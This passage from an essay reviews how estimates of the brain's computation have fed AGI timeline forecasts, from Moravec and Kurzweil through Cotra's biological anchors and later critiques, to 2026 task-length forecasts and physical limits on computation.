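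A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of combinations, but that is still 3 × 10^150 steps. By Lloyd's formula, the number of operations the universe could have done grows with the square of its age, so a universe a trillion times older could have done about 10^144, which is still too few. Only something like Jordan's low-energy quantum computer could exceed this limit, and only in principle.

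Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, calculates that a blind search on a conventional computer can cover at most about 398 bits, since Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations is about 2^398. Each extra bit doubles the work, so an error of a factor of a million in Lloyd's figure would change this limit by only 20 bits. Özkural applies the limit to a machine that tries every possible program to find one that explains its data. Without prior knowledge, the machine can't be sure of finding a program longer than about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text.

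Brains and neural networks contain far more information than that, so neither learning nor evolution can have found them by trying every possibility. Training a network works because each adjustment starts from the results of earlier ones. Özkural similarly concludes that a learning machine has to build on what it already knows.

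## What the comparisons imply for AGI timelines

People have long used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Early forecasts estimated when a computer as fast as a brain would become affordable. They were fairly accurate about hardware, but fast hardware didn't produce AGI. Later forecasts estimated the computation needed to train an AGI, and those estimates vary even more than the ones for the brain.

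### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and personal computers roughly two decades later. Supercomputers reached it early. By 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator was running at 41 teraflops, four times his figure.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used his later estimate of 10^14 and predicted that the biggest supercomputers would pass it within a decade. He expected AGI to take longer, because nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months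 in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Based on that trend, he expected affordable hardware in the 2020s.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, and a computer to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He allowed the nine years in between mostly for software, which he thought researchers could develop by studying the brain in increasing detail.

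Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022, runs at 0.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Kurzweil was too optimistic. A $10,000 chip that Carlsmith cited in 2020 ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted.

A fast computer does nothing without the right program, but Moravec argued that software tends to keep pace with hardware, because researchers can't develop a program until they have a machine able to run it. A robot whose computer ran a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and one with 100 million could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions per second.

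He also pointed to Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but that share is a guess. Phones have since beaten grandmasters with far less computing power, so better software can greatly reduce the hardware a task needs.

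Summit's peak speed was 2,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and 20 times Kurzweil's, and no AGI followed. Moravec could answer that nobody tried to build AGI on Summit. But the computing power to train the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, existed about five years before the model. Training it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Summit's tensor cores could have done that in 70 days at peak speed, or perhaps half a year at a realistic speed, if its memory and network had kept up. OpenAI published its first, far weaker GPT model in the month Summit launched.

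### From running a brain to training one

According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numbers were "very much in flux".

She estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the amount of computation required on several "biological anchors", each a different estimate of how much computation it took to train the human brain.

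The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation the brain does from birth to age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^24 FLOP, which Summit could have done in 58 days at its 64-bit peak.

A 2022 explainer from Epoch AI puts Cotra's own lifetime anchor much higher, at about 10^27 FLOP, which she raised to 10^28. The gap probably comes from an allowance for human engineering being worse than nature's. According to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, shared in *Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog, Cotra judged machine learning to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. That would turn 10^24 into 3 × 10^26. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so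 they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. The total was about 10^41 FLOP, which would have taken Summit a million times the age of the universe. If this computation was spread over 500 million years, each ancestor alive at a given time did about 6,000 FLOP/s. Simulating a worm's 302 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and using that rate instead would raise the anchor to about 6 × 10^45 FLOP.

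Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors between these two. For these, she assumed a network that does as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and then estimated how much experience it needs. Networks with more parameters need more examples, and some examples take longer than others. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but a business plan may take months to test. Cotra called the time needed to tell whether a change to the model helped the "effective horizon length", and considered values from one second to 32 years. She thought this was her largest source of uncertainty.

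| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None (all the anchors are too low) | – | 10% |

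Even the shortest-horizon estimate assumes that machines learn very inefficiently. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^32 FLOP amounts to three billion years of experience, 100 million times what a person has had by age 32.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together these rates multiply the effective computation available by about 2.5 a year. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and about an 8% chance by 2030.

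### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Developers passed the simple lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP within two years of Cotra's report. The figures for the newer models in this table are outside estimates.

| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 | Share of Cotra's 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 0.025% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 0.2% |
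| GPT-5, 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 5% |

None of these models can do almost all the intellectual work that people do, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods their developers used. Cotra expected this, and gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that the computation used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had a good chance of being enough for transformative AI.

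The brain may learn more from each operation than current networks do, or it may start with much of what it needs already in place. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and the lifetime anchor doesn't count the computation that took. These explanations seem more likely than 10^15 FLOP/s being too low an estimate for the brain. Grok 4's training would equal a 32-year lifetime only if the brain did 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's whole range of 10^13 to 10^17.

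The evolution anchor counts all the computation in evolution's search and assumes that no search method could be more efficient. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude less than the anchor's 10^41. The anchors give little guidance about where in that range AGI might fall.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI systems speed up AI research before they reach human level. This feedback moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let developers train the same AI system with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten.

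*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay Alexander published in 2026, reports that John Crox checked both models in 2025 against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, with physical computation contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3. Alexander gives 3.6 for both the expected growth in effective compute and the actual growth in physical computation, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If the expected figure was closer to the 2.5 that follows from Cotra's rates after 2025, the forecast was even further off.

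In five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at 3.6x a year and about 140,000-fold at 10.7x a year. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's typical compute requirement at 12 orders of magnitude. Dividing 12 by the orders of magnitude gained each year gives a rough number of years from GPT-3 until that requirement is met.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
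|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Nearly all of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms improve. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, partly because AlexNet's task was narrow and many researchers could work on it directly. She estimated that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

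Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which together moved its forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to 2030. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date to 2034, and cutting the computation needed for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 moved it to 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates alone, but much of the change came from dropping the higher figure, which was based mostly on Cotra's comparisons with the brain. Crox replaced it with an extrapolation from his guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a number he admits is hard to support with data.

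It is also too early to call 2030 right and 2052 wrong, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. But the data do show that Cotra underestimated the growth of one of her main inputs.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines telling Moravec in 1988 that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky compares this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to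 predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

He is confident that a mind as capable as a person's could use fewer operations than the brain does. Neurons can do only about 100 steps in a row in the time it takes to recognise something, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row each second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, though the reverse often isn't possible. If he is right, matching the brain's operation count is sufficient but far from necessary, so the brain estimate can't be used to predict a date for AGI.

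Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's model was meant to inform views about timelines and was never presented as a complete forecast. Epoch AI similarly describes training one huge model as a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the resulting date is a soft upper bound. This is a good defence of the model's purpose, but it works only if the anchors are high enough, and Cotra herself assigned a 10% probability to all of them being too low.

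Another reply is that even a large error in the compute requirement can shift the forecast by only a few years. If computers double in speed every year, an error of a factor of 100 in Moravec's estimate would move his date by only seven years. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. Effective compute would grow that much in ten years if it increased by a factor of 2.5 a year, and in four years at a factor of 10.7. While growth is this fast, the choice between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s matters less than the growth rate. But if spending or chips reach a limit first, a higher requirement could delay AGI indefinitely.

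Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolating from 1900 would not have produced an aeroplane. Alexander argues that this hasn't happened and that progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms. The nearest thing to an exception is a method introduced in 2024 that lets models work through a problem at length before answering, but Alexander considers it too small to explain Cotra's error.

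He may be underrating it. GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took only about half that, but GPT-5 was more capable. Cotra's method treats training computation as the main measure of progress, which would rank these two models in the wrong order. Still, Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up so far, that AGI would come before the 2050s either because the current approach worked quickly or because people who found it too slow would invent another.

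Other critics accepted the method but doubted that it justified so much confidence. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model depended mostly on one or two inputs, and remarked in passing on how little work had gone into the input for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices where she should have used ranges. The model gave early dates a probability of 10% or less, and using ranges would probably have raised it.

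### A brain estimate used to argue for a long wait

Brain estimates can also support later dates for AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, with a limit of $25 an hour.

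An H100 chip uses 700 watts to do about 10^15 operations per second, which is Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost seven cents an hour. A machine running at 10^20 FLOP/s would need 100,000 of these chips, and its electricity would cost $7,000 an hour, not including the price of the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. They allowed for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain, and gave a 16% chance that AGI would be cheap enough by 2043.

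"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies a 16% chance of cheap hardware by nine other probabilities to reach a final estimate of 0.4%. The other probabilities include a 60% chance that someone invents the algorithms, 40% that AI learns to do jobs faster than people learn them, 60% that robots become cheap and capable, and 70% that no war interferes. If cheap hardware were certain, the final estimate would rise only to 2.5%, so the brain estimate isn't the main reason for such low odds.

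The number of steps is a bigger reason. Ten steps with an 80% chance each would still give just 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that each of theirs already assumes success in the earlier steps. That method is correct but hard to apply honestly. In a world that has the algorithms, cheap hardware and fast learning, capable robots may be much more likely than 60%. Their definition is also stricter than most, since it excludes a machine that could do all office work but couldn't fix a pipe.

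### What the physical limits add

Summit would have to become 2.7 × 10^33 times faster to reach Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter, which takes 111 doublings. In 2000, Lloyd started from a computer doing 10^10 operations per second, 40 orders of magnitude below the limit, and calculated that computers would reach the limit in 250 years if they kept improving at their usual pace. This pace works out to one doubling every 1.9 years. At the same pace, a successor to Summit would reach the limit in about 2227.

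Neither calculation gives a date for AGI, because both end at physical limits far above the brain's computing power. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s, the highest figure that Carlsmith takes seriously for the brain, requires only about 12 of the 111 doublings between Summit and Lloyd's limit. If that limit were a trillion times lower, the extrapolation would end 75 years sooner, but the outlook for AGI would be unchanged. The limits show that physics allows much more computation than the brain performs, but not when, or whether, anyone will achieve it.

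Energy is more informative about the highest training estimates. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. Doing the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP at an H100's efficiency would take all of that power for 110 million years, and even at the estimated efficiency ceiling for conventional chips it would take about 500,000 years. Nobody will reach AGI by repeating evolution operation for operation on that kind of hardware. Cotra's more typical estimate of 10^35 FLOP would take 110 years of the world's energy on H100s, or about six months' worth at the ceiling. So if AGI needs that much computation with 2020 algorithms, most of the improvement has to come from software, and the laws of physics can't be used to forecast software progress.

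### Forecasts in 2026

Alexander says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail. Few of these forecasts still start from estimates of the brain. The AI Futures team, known for its scenarios of very rapid progress, bases its forecasts on the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2026 the best systems were approaching tasks of one working day. The team guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development substantially once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Going from a working day to a working month takes between four and five doublings, and calculating this requires no estimate of the brain. The weak point is now the guess about how long the tasks must be, and Alexander warns that the measured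 task lengths may not translate well to real work.

Cotra's framework has stayed in use longer than her anchors. A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a climate model because people who disagree about the inputs can substitute their own and see how the results change. The reviewer thought AGI would need much less computation than Cotra estimated. Crox also substituted his own input, replacing a requirement based on the brain with one based on what AI systems could already do.
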